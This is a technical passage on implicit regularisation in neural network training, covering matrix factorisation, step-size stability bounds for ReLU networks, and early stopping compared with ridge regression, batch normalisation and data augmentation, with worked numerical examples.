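In the two-weight example, we can write the weights as w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂² and train u₁ and u₂ instead. This rules out negative weights but leaves every non-negative pair available. Both u's start at the same positive number α. Each grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to its input, so with input (1, 2) the relative growth rate of u₂ is twice that of u₁. With very small steps, training from α = 1 leads to the weights (1.35, 1.82), and training from α = 0.01 leads to about (0.02, 2.49). As α goes to zero, the weights approach (0, 2.5). Their sum, 2.5, is the smallest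 of any non-negative solution, whereas the minimum-norm solution (1, 2) has a sum of 3. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, for squared weights in general, the limit as α goes to zero has the smallest sum, provided that the limit exists and fits the data.

They mainly studied matrices. Suppose we want to recover a large matrix X from only a few hundred linear measurements, such as some of its entries. By the argument above, gradient descent on the entries of X, starting from zero, finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. If the measurements are individual entries, this solution sets all the others to zero, so training learns nothing about them.

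Gunasekar and colleagues instead wrote X = UUᵀ and trained U. They made U as large as X, so the factorisation could express every candidate matrix (symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues). In one experiment the true matrix was 50 by 50 with rank 2, and they used 300 measurements, far too few to determine a general symmetric matrix of that size. Gradient descent still reconstructed the matrix well when it started close to zero and took small steps.

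"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" (2017) conjectured that gradient descent on a factorised matrix, in the limit of tiny steps and tiny initial values, finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure the strengths of its independent patterns. The paper proved the conjecture only for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. Random measurement matrices generally do not commute.

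In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019) studied products of more than two matrices. In their analysis, the strength σ of a pattern grows at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N) in a product of N matrices. The rate does not depend on σ when N = 1, is proportional to σ when N = 2, and favours strong patterns even more when N is larger. Weak patterns stay near zero, so the product has approximately low rank, and this tendency strengthens with depth. With few observations, these factorisations recovered the matrix better than minimising the nuclear norm did.

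Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, constructed counterexamples to the nuclear-norm conjecture. They showed that, under some assumptions, training a product of two matrices from infinitesimally small weights is equivalent to a procedure that searches for a low-rank solution by raising the rank step by step. With three or more matrices, the starting weights can be much larger, so the effect is more likely at the starting sizes people use in practice.

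### Finite steps and noisy batches

The results on matrices assume steps so small that the weights follow a smooth path, the gradient flow. Real steps have a finite size η, and Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated the effect. If the weights follow the gradient flow from w for a time η, they arrive at

w − η∇L + (η²/2) H∇L + terms of order η³

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A gradient descent step lands at w − η∇L, which differs by (η²/2)H∇L. Since H∇L equals half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², a small addition to the loss removes the difference. Gradient descent on L stays close to the gradient flow on

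L_GD(w) = L(w) + (η/4) ‖∇L(w)‖²

The error in each step is then of order η³ instead of η². With a single weight w, the loss ½kw² and ηk = 0.2, a gradient descent step multiplies the weight by 0.8. Gradient flow on the original loss multiplies it by 0.819, and gradient flow on the modified loss by 0.803.

The added term penalises steep regions and grows with the step size. It is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so a minimum of the original loss is still a minimum of the modified loss. However, the term changes the path gradient descent takes, which can lead to a different minimum.

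Different minima can express the same function. Barrett and Dherin illustrate their result with the model f(x) = abx, trained on one example, and find that larger steps end at smaller values of a and b. All weights that fit the example have the same product ab, so they express the same function. In linear regression started from zero weights, the extra term does not change the end point, because its gradient is also a weighted sum of the training inputs. Their stronger evidence for an effect on predictions is an experiment with a residual network on CIFAR-10, where explicitly adding a multiple of ‖∇L‖² to the loss improved test accuracy.

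Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to SGD. Let Lₖ be the loss on batch k, with m batches in each pass through the data. The modified loss is

L_SGD(w) = L(w) + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ(w)‖²

which equals

L(w) + (η/4) ‖∇L(w)‖² + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ(w) − ∇L(w)‖²

The last term measures how much the gradient varies between batches, so SGD also tends to avoid regions that suit some examples at the expense of others. For small batches, and if the gradients are diverse enough, the whole penalty is proportional to η divided by the batch size. This fits the common finding that small batches and large steps have similar effects on test accuracy. As with full-batch gradient descent, Smith and colleagues found that adding the penalty to the loss explicitly could raise test accuracy when the step size was small.

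The formula gives the average position after one pass, over all orders of the batches, and assumes that each example appears once per pass. It also assumes that mη is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and a step size of 0.1, mη is 50. The experiments with an explicit penalty are therefore better evidence about practical training than the derivation.

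The form of the penalty depends on the optimiser. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds that for Adam the corresponding term involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Depending on the settings and the stage of training, the term either penalises this sum or, more typically, works against reducing it.

### Minima that are too sharp for the step size

The modified loss is accurate only for small steps, and a stability argument becomes more informative as steps grow. Suppose a model has one weight w and the loss has a minimum at w = 0. Near the minimum, the loss is approximately ½sw², where s is its curvature, and each step multiplies w by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.1 and s = 15, the factor is −0.5, so w crosses the minimum at every step but gets closer each time. With s = 25, the factor is −1.5, and each step takes w further away. Gradient descent can settle only if s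 is at most 2/η.

With many weights, the same condition applies to the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and measures the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. A minimum that meets the condition is stable. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) shows that the condition is also necessary for stability under SGD. In practice, the sharpness often rises during full-batch training until it hovers around 2/η, a state researchers call the edge of stability.

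In a linear model the sharpness is the same at every minimum, so the step size cannot favour one fitting function over another. In a ReLU network it differs. Mulayoff and colleagues studied networks with one input and one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ) + c

and used half the mean squared error as the loss. They proved that if f fits all the training data, has no corner exactly at a training input, and has some setting of its weights that is stable for step size η, then

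∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2

The left-hand side adds up the slope changes of f, as in the cost of weight decay for such networks, but multiplies each one by a weight g that depends on where the corner lies. Let X be a training input picked at random. Then g(x) is the smaller of two quantities, g₋(x) and g₊(x), where

g₋(x) = P(X < x)² · E[x − X | X < x] · sqrt(1 + E[X | X < x]²)

and g₊(x) is the same expression for the inputs to the right of x. So g is large in the middle of the data, small near the edges and zero beyond them.

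The proof starts from the sharpness. At a minimum that fits all the data, the Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇f(xⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ

where ∇f(xⱼ) lists how the prediction at xⱼ responds to each weight. The sharpness is therefore high when a small change in the weights moves many predictions at once. A steep unit that is active on half of the data has this effect, whereas one that is active on a single example hardly does. The same function can have sharp and flat versions, since a unit can have a large a and a small w or the reverse. Mulayoff and colleagues showed that even the flattest version has sharpness of at least

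1 + 2 ∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx

The 1 comes from the offset c, which moves every prediction equally. Because the sharpness can be at most 2/η, the bound follows.

Suppose the training inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the largest change of slope that a stable fitting function can have at a given position if it has no other corner between −2 and 2.

| Position of the corner | Weight g | Largest slope change, η = 0.5 | Largest slope change, η = 1 |
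|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.288 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.045 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| beyond 2 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

Mulayoff and colleagues trained such networks from the same starting weights with different step sizes. Larger steps gave smoother functions, particularly in the middle of the data, and the sharpness at the end of training matched 2/η. The function from the largest step size was flat in the centre but changed slope considerably outside the range of the training inputs. This is possible because the weight function is zero there.

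The theorem has two practical limits. Very smooth fitting functions tend to have corners at training inputs. The bound then needs an extra term, which is small only when the network has few surplus units relative to the number of examples. Many training schedules also lower the step size towards the end, which loosens the bound.

Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, generalised the bound to several inputs and used it to show a gap between representational and effective capacity. With enough units, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The paper gives a function that no such network can approximate closely at a stable minimum, however small the fixed step size, although a network with two hidden layers can represent it at a stable minimum. Networks with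 one hidden layer can still approximate sufficiently smooth functions at stable minima.

This restriction depends on the training inputs. A network function can be constant up to x = 3 and have any number of steep corners after that, all from units that switch on to the right of 3. If every training input lies to the left of 3 and has that constant as its label, only the offset c affects the training predictions. The sharpness is then 1, and gradient descent that starts at these weights stays there for any step size up to 2. Arpit and colleagues' definition allows any data set, so under it stability rules out far fewer functions than it does when the inputs are fixed.

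### Noisy labels with one input

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, removed the assumption that the network fits every label. For any function whose sharpness is at most 2/η, with training inputs between −M and M (and M at least 1), they proved

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + M · sqrt(2L)

where L is the training loss. A function that does not fit the data exactly gets a little more freedom to bend.

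When the labels contain random noise, a function that passes through every label must zigzag, and for evenly spaced inputs its weighted slope change grows in proportion to n². At a fixed step size, the bound eventually rules out such a function however many units the network has, so gradient descent here cannot settle at a solution that memorises the training labels. To do so, it would need a step size that shrinks like 1/n², so twice as many examples would require steps about four times smaller.

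Away from the edges of the data, where g stays above a fixed positive value, the bound limits the unweighted change of slope. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the middle two thirds of their range qualifies. Qiao and colleagues proved that, in such an interval, the generalisation gap of every stable solution shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors, so 32 times as much data cuts the bound on the gap to about a quarter.

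They also proved an upper bound on the squared difference between the learned function and the true one. The bound shrinks like n^(−4/5), which is nearly the best rate any method can achieve for functions with a limited total change of slope. Kernel methods, which predict with a fixed weighted average of the training labels, cannot do better than n^(−2/3).

The faster rate holds only if the trained network fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does. Qiao and colleagues checked this in experiments but did not prove that gradient descent achieves it. A step size that is too large also excludes functions as curved as the true one. In their experiments, test error followed the classical U-shape as step size increased, even though the network was overparameterised throughout.

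### Stability compared with weight decay

For networks with one input, stability and weight decay both limit how much the slope of the fitted function changes. Savarese and colleagues' formula for the smallest sum of squared weights treats corners the same wherever they lie, while stability does not limit corners outside the range of the data. Mulayoff and colleagues add that Savarese's result describes a trained network only if training reaches a minimum-norm solution, which their own bound does not assume.

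For given inputs and a given step size, stability rules out some fitting functions and does not rank the rest, whereas a weight decay penalty only ranks functions. In this respect, stability is closer than weight decay to what Hernández-García means by explicit regularisation, but it still counts as implicit in his scheme because the excluded functions remain in H₀.

The two differ sharply when there are many inputs. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, analysed networks with one hidden layer whose d inputs are uniformly distributed in a ball.

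| | Low norm (weight decay) | Stability at step size η |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a corner | the same everywhere | large in the middle of the data, zero outside |
| Depends on the training inputs | no | yes |
| Worst-case generalisation gap | shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) | shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) |

For low-norm solutions, halving the guaranteed upper bound on the generalisation gap takes 16 times as much data, whatever the input dimension. For stable solutions, halving the worst-case gap takes at least 45 times as much data with 10 input dimensions, and more than a thousand trillion times as much with 100.

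This happens because the weight g falls to almost nothing near the surface of the ball, where most of the volume lies in high dimensions. About 65 per cent of a 10-dimensional ball lies within a tenth of the radius from the surface. Flat cuts in many directions can also each slice off a small cap. A unit that is active only in one cap affects few examples, so it can have large weights without making the minimum sharp. With enough such units, the network can fit the noise piece by piece, which the researchers call neural shattering.

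They observed this when training a network with 2,048 units to learn a linear function of 10 inputs from 512 examples with noise of variance 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit was active on at most a tenth of the examples, and the mean squared error was about 1.1, roughly the variance of the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, all units remained active and the error was 0.055. The smaller step size does not explain the improvement, because by itself it would have loosened the stability limit.

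### How the shape of the data changes the limit

Gradient descent without weight decay often does well on images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs, even though large steps guarantee little in high dimensions. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the structure of real data, which tend to lie close to surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the inputs.

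They proved that if the inputs lie in a mixture of m-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the gap for stable solutions shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), up to logarithmic factors and a term that does not depend on dimension. The exponent depends on m, not on the dimension of the larger space. Intuitively, the only part of a unit's weight vector that affects its output is the part that lies along the data, so the extra directions do not help it isolate single examples.

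By contrast, stability puts almost no limit on memorising when the data lie on the surface of a sphere. A hyperplane can separate any one such point from all the others, so one ReLU unit per example suffices to fit any labels. Each unit is active on a single example and adds very little sharpness. For n examples with labels between −1 and 1, the network's sharpness is at most 1 + 3/n, so with 1,000 examples the solution is stable for every step size up to about 1.99. A minimum that fits random labels could therefore be stable even with large steps.

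In an experiment with 50 inputs and noisy labels, the same network was trained on points from a sphere and on points from 20 lines through the space. When trained on the sphere, it quickly memorised the noise, and its error against the true function was 1.02, about the noise variance, compared with 0.07 when trained on the lines. Most units in the sphere-trained network were active on less than a tenth of the data, while many units in the line-trained network were active on 10 to 40 per cent.

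They also compared 30,000 MNIST images with random Gaussian inputs, labelling both with the same function. Gradient descent soon fitted the Gaussian data exactly, but on MNIST it resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps. For networks with one hidden layer, the stability bound offers a mechanism for the difference Arpit and colleagues had found between real images and noise, because the training inputs determine how much a given step size restricts the learned function. The researchers have not extended the proofs to deeper networks.

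## Early stopping, batch normalisation and data augmentation

Hernández-García's definition classes early stopping, batch normalisation and data augmentation as implicit regularisation because none of them removes functions from the model. Weight decay and dropout usually do not remove functions either, so the label is useful only if the three techniques differ from those two in some other way. For early stopping in linear models, the difference is slight.

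### One gradient step and one penalty

Take again the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with the single training input (1, 2) and the label 5. Gradient descent from zero with step size 0.1 reaches (0.5, 1) after one step and (0.75, 1.5) after two, on its way to (1, 2). Ridge regression, the statistical name for linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights, minimises

½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

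Because of the factor ½ in the penalty, λ must be twice as large as in the earlier weight decay example to give the same penalty. The minimum is at 5/(5 + λ) · (1, 2). With λ = 5 this is (0.5, 1), the same weights as after one gradient step. With λ ≈ 1.67 it is (0.75, 1.5), the same as after two. In general, t steps match λ = 5/(2ᵗ − 1). The match holds for every label, so no one could tell from the final weights alone whether the user had stopped early or added a penalty.

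With one example, the weights can move in only one direction. With several, the two methods may treat different directions differently. Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row per example. Its singular value decomposition gives a set of perpendicular directions in weight space, each with a singular value σ that measures how strongly the training inputs vary along it. Along each direction the problem reduces to a single weight w with loss ½(σw − c)², where c is the part of the labels that this direction can explain. The weight c/σ fits that part exactly. Each gradient step multiplies the remaining distance to c/σ by 1 − ησ², where η is the step size, so after t steps from zero the weight has covered the fraction

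1 − (1 − ησ²)ᵗ

of the way. For ridge regression, setting the derivative σ(σw − c) + λw to zero gives the fraction

σ²/(σ² + λ)

With the single input (1, 2), σ² is 5 and ησ² is 0.5, which gives the halving at each step.

Both methods fit the strong directions first and limit the fit in the weak ones, but at different rates. Suppose a second training example has the input (0.4, −0.2), which is at right angles to the first input and has σ² = 0.2. The table shows the fraction that each method fits when λ = 1/(ηt).

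| Steps | λ | Strong direction, gradient descent | Strong direction, ridge | Weak direction, gradient descent | Weak direction, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

No single λ makes ridge regression match ten gradient steps in both directions. With λ = 0.005 it matches them in the strong direction, but it would then fit 98 per cent of the weak direction, where gradient descent has fitted only 18 per cent.

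### How far apart the errors can be

In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) used this comparison to bound the error. They let the step size go to zero, so that training time t is continuous, and set λ = 1/t. With s = tσ², the fractions become 1 − e^(−s) for early stopping and s/(1 + s) for ridge regression. The first is always between 1 and 1.2985 times the second.

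Suppose the labels come from true weights plus random noise. The expected squared error of the learned weights then has two parts in each direction. The first comes from the signal that the method leaves unfitted, and it is never larger for early stopping than for ridge regression. The second comes from the noise that the method fits. It grows with the square of the fraction fitted, so for early stopping it is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. The total error of early stopping is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, at every stopping time and for any training inputs.

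Ali and colleagues proved the same bound for the error on new inputs, averaged over true weights that favour no direction. With the same averaging, the error at the best stopping time is between 1 and 1.22 times the error at the best λ. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the ratio was 1.004. When they compared the two methods at equal weight norms instead of at λ = 1/t, the errors differed by at most 0.5 per cent.

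That work left open whether the bound on prediction error also held for every fixed set of true weights. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of it, under assumptions about the distribution of the inputs and the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The error of early-stopped gradient descent is at most a constant factor times that of ridge regression, though the constant may exceed 1.69. Ridge regression, however, can be much worse than gradient descent, even with the best λ. This is probably because, as the table shows, the shortfall of gradient descent in a strong direction shrinks exponentially fast, while that of ridge regression, λ/(σ² + λ), shrinks only in proportion to λ. If the true weights lie mostly in strong directions, any λ large enough to suppress noise elsewhere also shrinks the signal. In one class of such problems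 with n examples, the worst-case error falls like n^(−12/13) for gradient descent but no faster than n^(−4/5) for ridge regression.

Stark and Steinberger (2025) favour an explicit penalty over early stopping in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*. They assume that the true weights favour no direction, in which case the best ridge regression is optimal on average. Early stopping cannot match its error except in trivial cases, whereas gradient descent on the loss with the best penalty gets steadily closer to it the longer it runs. This is compatible with the other results, because Ali and colleagues found that early stopping's excess error is small under the same assumption. Which method has the lower error depends on how the true weights line up with the inputs.

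Early stopping and ridge regularisation largely substitute for each other. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) reports experiments with gradient descent on ridge regression losses with different λ. Stopping early helped only when λ was below its best value, and it then gave about the same error as the best λ.

Part of the correspondence holds for other losses. Wu and colleagues cite a proof that, for every smooth convex loss, the weights found by gradient descent and those found with a matching penalty differ in norm by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) bounds the error of early-stopped gradient descent for models such as logistic regression, but its bounds are less precise than those for squared error. Deep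 networks do not have convex losses, so neither result covers them.

### What early stopping leaves out

Early stopping does not reduce the effective capacity of the two-weight model, contrary to what Hernández-García writes, whether the data set can be anything or the input is fixed and only the label varies. With the input (1, 2) and the label y, one gradient step leads to (y/10) · (1, 2), so varying y traces the same line as full training. Reaching (1, 2) in one step requires the label 10 instead of 5. The same holds for ridge regression with λ = 5, because both methods reach a positive fraction of the fully trained solution in every direction that the inputs span.

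Early stopping restricts the weights that training can reach when the labels have a limited range. If the labels lie between −5 and 5, full training can return any weights on the segment from (−1, −2) to (1, 2). Stopping after one step halves the length of this segment, as does ridge regression with λ = 5. Early stopping also lowers the effective model complexity, because after one step the training prediction is only 2.5 when the label is 5. In a linear model, early stopping and weight decay restrict training in nearly the same way, so capacity gives little reason to put them in different categories.

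What remains is a difference in how the user specifies the restriction. Ali and colleagues show that the weights after t steps exactly minimise a loss with a penalty, but one whose strength differs between directions:

σ²/((1 − ησ²)^(−t) − 1)

Early stopping has a separate regularisation strength in each direction, which takes the place of the single λ that ridge regression applies to all directions. The user chooses the number of steps, and the strengths then depend on the training inputs. In the example with two inputs, ten steps correspond to a strength of 0.005 in the strong direction and 0.89 in the weak one.

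The correspondence between early stopping and weight decay is looser in deep networks. Zhang and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet and recorded its best test accuracy during training and its accuracy at the end. Without regularisers, the best was 63.16 per cent and the final figure 59.80. With weight decay alone, they were 72.57 and 67.18. Stopping early therefore helped more when weight decay was on, whereas it should have helped less if the two had the same effect. These gains may be overestimates, because the researchers used the test images to find the best stopping point. On CIFAR-10 they saw no benefit from stopping early.

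### Batch normalisation keeps the same functions

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. If a unit's sums z over a batch have mean μ and standard deviation s, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift, then

output = γ · (z − μ)/s + β

If the sums are 1, 2 and 3, the normalised values (z − μ)/s are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Without the scale γ and shift β, every unit's outputs would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scale and shift remove this restriction. With γ = 0.816 and β = 2, the standard deviation and mean of the original sums, the layer gives back 1, 2 and 3.

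After training, the network usually replaces the batch statistics with fixed averages from training, so its prediction for one image no longer depends on others. The output is then a constant times z plus another constant, which an ordinary unit can compute with suitable weights and offset. Conversely, some choice of γ and β makes a normalised unit compute the same function as any ordinary one. Networks with and without batch normalisation can therefore express exactly the same functions. Of the three techniques, batch normalisation fits the implicit label best, because it leaves H₀ unchanged and was not designed as a regulariser.

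Zhang and colleagues removed it from their small Inception network on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy without data augmentation.

| | With batch normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 85.75% | 82.00% |
| Weight decay | 86.03% | 83.00% |

Removing batch normalisation lowered test accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points. All four networks classified every training image correctly, and without weight decay both versions also fitted all the random labels. There is therefore no sign in the random-label test that batch normalisation limits what the network can memorise. Batch normalisation also steadied the training curve. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it helps but is unlikely to be the fundamental reason why the network generalises, since the network still did well without it.

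### Noise from the batch, and the solutions it favours

One possible source of the gain is noise. An image whose sum is 2 has the normalised value 0 in a batch with sums 1, 2 and 3, but −1.22 in a batch with sums 2, 3 and 4. During training, the network's output for an image therefore depends on the other images in the batch. The mean of a batch of m examples typically differs from the mean of the whole training set by s/√m, where s is now the standard deviation over the whole set. This difference is about 0.35 standard deviations for batches of 8 and 0.09 for batches of 128.

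A small model shows that this noise can act like a penalty. Let a single normalised value predict a label by squared error, and let the labels follow a straight line, y = kz plus noise. With the statistics of the whole training set, the best scale is γ = ks. With batch statistics, the squares of the normalised values average exactly 1 in every batch, so, with β at its best value, the expected error is a constant plus

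γ² − 2γk · E[s_B]

where E[s_B] is the average standard deviation within a batch. The minimum is at γ = k · E[s_B], and this is smaller than ks because small batches understate the spread on average. If the sums follow a bell curve, γ is about 10 per cent too small with batches of 8 and 0.6 per cent too small with batches of 128. The noise therefore shrinks predictions a little, as ridge regression does, and the effect fades as batches grow.

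Batch normalisation also changes which classifier has the lowest loss, even without noise. Suppose two examples have the label +1 and the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 1). Without normalisation, gradient descent on an exponential loss moves towards the maximum-margin direction, (1, 0), which gives the second example twice the score of the first. Now suppose a simplified normalisation only rescales the scores so that their root mean square is always γ. At a given γ, the sum of e^(−score) over the examples is smallest when all the scores are equal. At γ = 3, the total loss is 0.17 for the direction (1, 0) and 0.10 for (1, −1), which gives both examples the same score.

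The two classifiers can label new inputs differently. At (1, 2), the direction (1, 0) gives a positive score and (1, −1) gives a negative one. A maximum-margin classifier depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, whereas this one tends to keep all the training examples equally far from its boundary. The calculation finds the lowest loss at each γ but does not prove that gradient descent reaches it. Which classifier is better depends on the data.

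Other accounts of batch normalisation concern the path of training more than its end point. In one, the length of the weight vector affects the effective learning rate, which also explains most of the benefit of weight decay in networks with batch normalisation. Hernández-García, citing Santurkar and colleagues, attributes the benefit of batch normalisation to a smoother loss. These accounts can all be true at once, and the ablation on CIFAR-10 cannot distinguish between them because removing the layers removes every effect together.

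### The penalty behind data augmentation

Zhang and colleagues class data augmentation as explicit regularisation, while Hernández-García and König class it as implicit. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) use a third criterion in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*. They call augmentation implicit because it acts on the training samples and is not a function of the model's parameters, but add that some forms can be turned into explicit regularisers.

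The conversion comes from Balestriero, Misra and LeCun (2022), in *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples*. Let T(x) be a randomly transformed copy of the input x. For a linear model with squared loss, the expected loss on one example is

(y − w · E[T(x)])² + wᵀ V w

where E[T(x)] is the average transformed input and V is the matrix of variances and covariances of its entries. The derivation is the same as for dropout in a linear model. The second term is the variance of the prediction, so it penalises weights that make the prediction change when the image does.

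In the two-weight model, let augmentation replace the training input (1, 2) with (0, 2) or (2, 2) at random, with the label 5 in both cases. The average input is still (1, 2), and only the first number varies, with variance 1. The expected loss is therefore

(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² + w₁²

The augmented loss has a minimum of zero at (0, 2.5). All the weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit the original example, but only these also fit both copies. Augmentation therefore selects one function from the line without shrinking the plane H₀. The choice is right if the label does not depend on x₁. If the true rule is x₁ + 2x₂, the augmented copies have the wrong labels, and the model learns to ignore x₁ even though it affects the label.

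Augmentation that adds independent noise with variance 5 to each input number gives the same penalty as ridge regression. V is then 5 times the identity matrix, so the penalty is 5(w₁² + w₂²), and on the example with label 5 the minimum is at (0.5, 1). One step of gradient descent, ridge regression with λ = 5, and training on noisy copies of the input all give these weights. The capacity definition classes ridge regression as explicit regularisation and the other two as implicit. Hernández-García and König mention the link between weight decay and noisy examples, and argue from it that weight decay is a crude form of augmentation that uses no knowledge of the data.

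For realistic transformations such as rotations, shifts and zooms, Balestriero, Misra and LeCun derived the averages and variances in closed form. A user can then train a linear model on the penalised loss, which amounts to training on infinitely many transformed images without generating any. In one experiment, they trained a linear classifier on 100 MNIST digits with small rotations, shifts and zooms. Test accuracy was 45.8 per cent with ten transformed copies of each digit and 55.8 per cent with the penalised loss. With 10,000 digits, the two methods performed equally well.

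In this form, augmentation is explicit regularisation under any definition that requires a visible term in the loss, although it removes no functions from the model class. The formula is exact only for linear models with squared loss. For deep networks it is approximately true when the transformations are small, with the network's sensitivity to each pixel taking the place of the weights.

As in the example with (0, 2) and (2, 2), augmentation helps in practice only where the transformation preserves the label, and this can vary by class. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet and allowed random crops to keep less and less of each picture. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on the class "academic gown" fell from 62 to 40 per cent. The effect of weight decay also varied by class. In a statistical test at 95 per cent confidence, cropping did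 not improve accuracy on 4.5 per cent of the classes, and weight decay did not improve it on 30.3 per cent.

### Augmentation with and without weight decay and dropout

Hernández-García and König tested whether data augmentation can make weight decay and dropout unnecessary. They used three convolutional architectures: All-CNN, which has 1.3 million weights in its version for small images, a wide residual network with 36.5 million, and DenseNet with 0.8 million. They trained these on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in eight combinations of network and data set, with no augmentation, light augmentation and heavier augmentation. Light augmentation flipped images horizontally and shifted them by up to 10 per cent of their size. Heavier augmentation also scaled, rotated and sheared them and changed their contrast and brightness. At each level they trained one version with the weight decay and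 dropout settings from the original publications and one with neither.

The table gives the average improvement in test accuracy relative to the same network without augmentation, weight decay or dropout.

| Augmentation | Without weight decay and dropout | With weight decay and dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (baseline) | 3.02% |
| Light | 8.46% | 7.88% |
| Heavier | 8.68% | 7.92% |

Averaged over the two levels of augmentation, the gain was 8.57 per cent with augmentation alone and 7.90 per cent with weight decay and dropout added. This difference of 0.67 is small compared with the standard deviations between cases, which ranged from 2.6 to 4.7. The published recipes combined light augmentation with weight decay and dropout, and switching off weight decay and dropout improved accuracy in four of the eight cases. These results show no average benefit from adding weight decay and dropout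 to augmentation, but they do not show that adding them did harm.

The averages leave out one result. On ImageNet, weight decay and dropout made the wide residual network 6.22 per cent worse than its baseline. Including this result would have lowered the 3.02 per cent in the table, so the omission makes explicit regularisation look better and does not help the researchers' argument.

A larger limitation is that Hernández-García and König kept the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs from the original papers, which were presumably tuned for networks with weight decay and dropout. They describe this as a conservative choice, because it puts the networks without these techniques at a disadvantage. However, their version of All-CNN and the wide residual network both use batch normalisation, so removing weight decay at a fixed learning rate also changes the effective learning rate. Weight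 decay and dropout were also always on or off together, so the experiment does not show the effect of either alone.

In other experiments, leaving the settings untuned put weight decay and dropout at a disadvantage. With half the training data, networks with augmentation alone kept 91.6 per cent of their full-data accuracy, compared with 88.8 per cent with weight decay and dropout added. With a tenth of the data, the figures were 68.1 and 61.2 per cent. When the researchers made All-CNN three layers deeper or shallower, accuracy dropped sharply with weight decay and dropout and changed little without them.

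Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks*, suggest that the original strengths of weight decay and dropout no longer suited the new conditions, and say that retuning might close the gap but would take considerable time. They also suggest that reduced effective capacity may have kept these networks from exploiting the augmented data. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that augmentation settings depend mostly on the kind of image and carry over from one network or data set size to another, which is a practical advantage.

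Zhang and colleagues' results are less favourable to augmentation alone. On CIFAR-10, adding weight decay to random cropping slightly lowered the accuracy of the small Inception network, from 89.31 to 89.05 per cent, but raised that of AlexNet from 79.66 to 81.22. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 59.80 per cent without regularisers, 72.95 with augmentation alone, and 77.84 with augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Augmentation accounted for most of the improvement on ImageNet, but weight decay and dropout added almost five points.

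## Can implicit regularisation be written as an explicit penalty?

Early stopping, dropout and gradient descent all act on linear models as though someone had added a penalty to the loss. The general claim would be that for every training procedure there is a function R of the weights such that the procedure returns a minimiser of

loss + R

If an explicit penalty in the loss could replace any implicit regulariser, the two kinds of regularisation would differ only in notation.

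The claim needs a weaker form when training fits every example. In the two-weight model with input (1, 2) and label 5, gradient descent from zero ends at (1, 2), which has the smallest norm of all weights with zero loss. But adding a penalty λ‖w‖² with any positive λ moves the minimum away from (1, 2). Most theoretical work therefore concerns whether training returns the weights with the smallest R among those that fit the data. Any R that satisfies the stronger claim also satisfies this one, because among weights with equal loss, the penalised loss is smallest where R is smallest.

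The answer depends on whether we fix the penalty R for a model and training procedure before seeing any data, let it vary with the training data, or fit it to the weights after training. Vardi and Shamir (2020) note in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* that if R may vary freely with the data, a suitable R always exists. It is 0 for the weights that training returns on that data set and 1 for all others. This R correctly describes the result of training but doesn't explain it.

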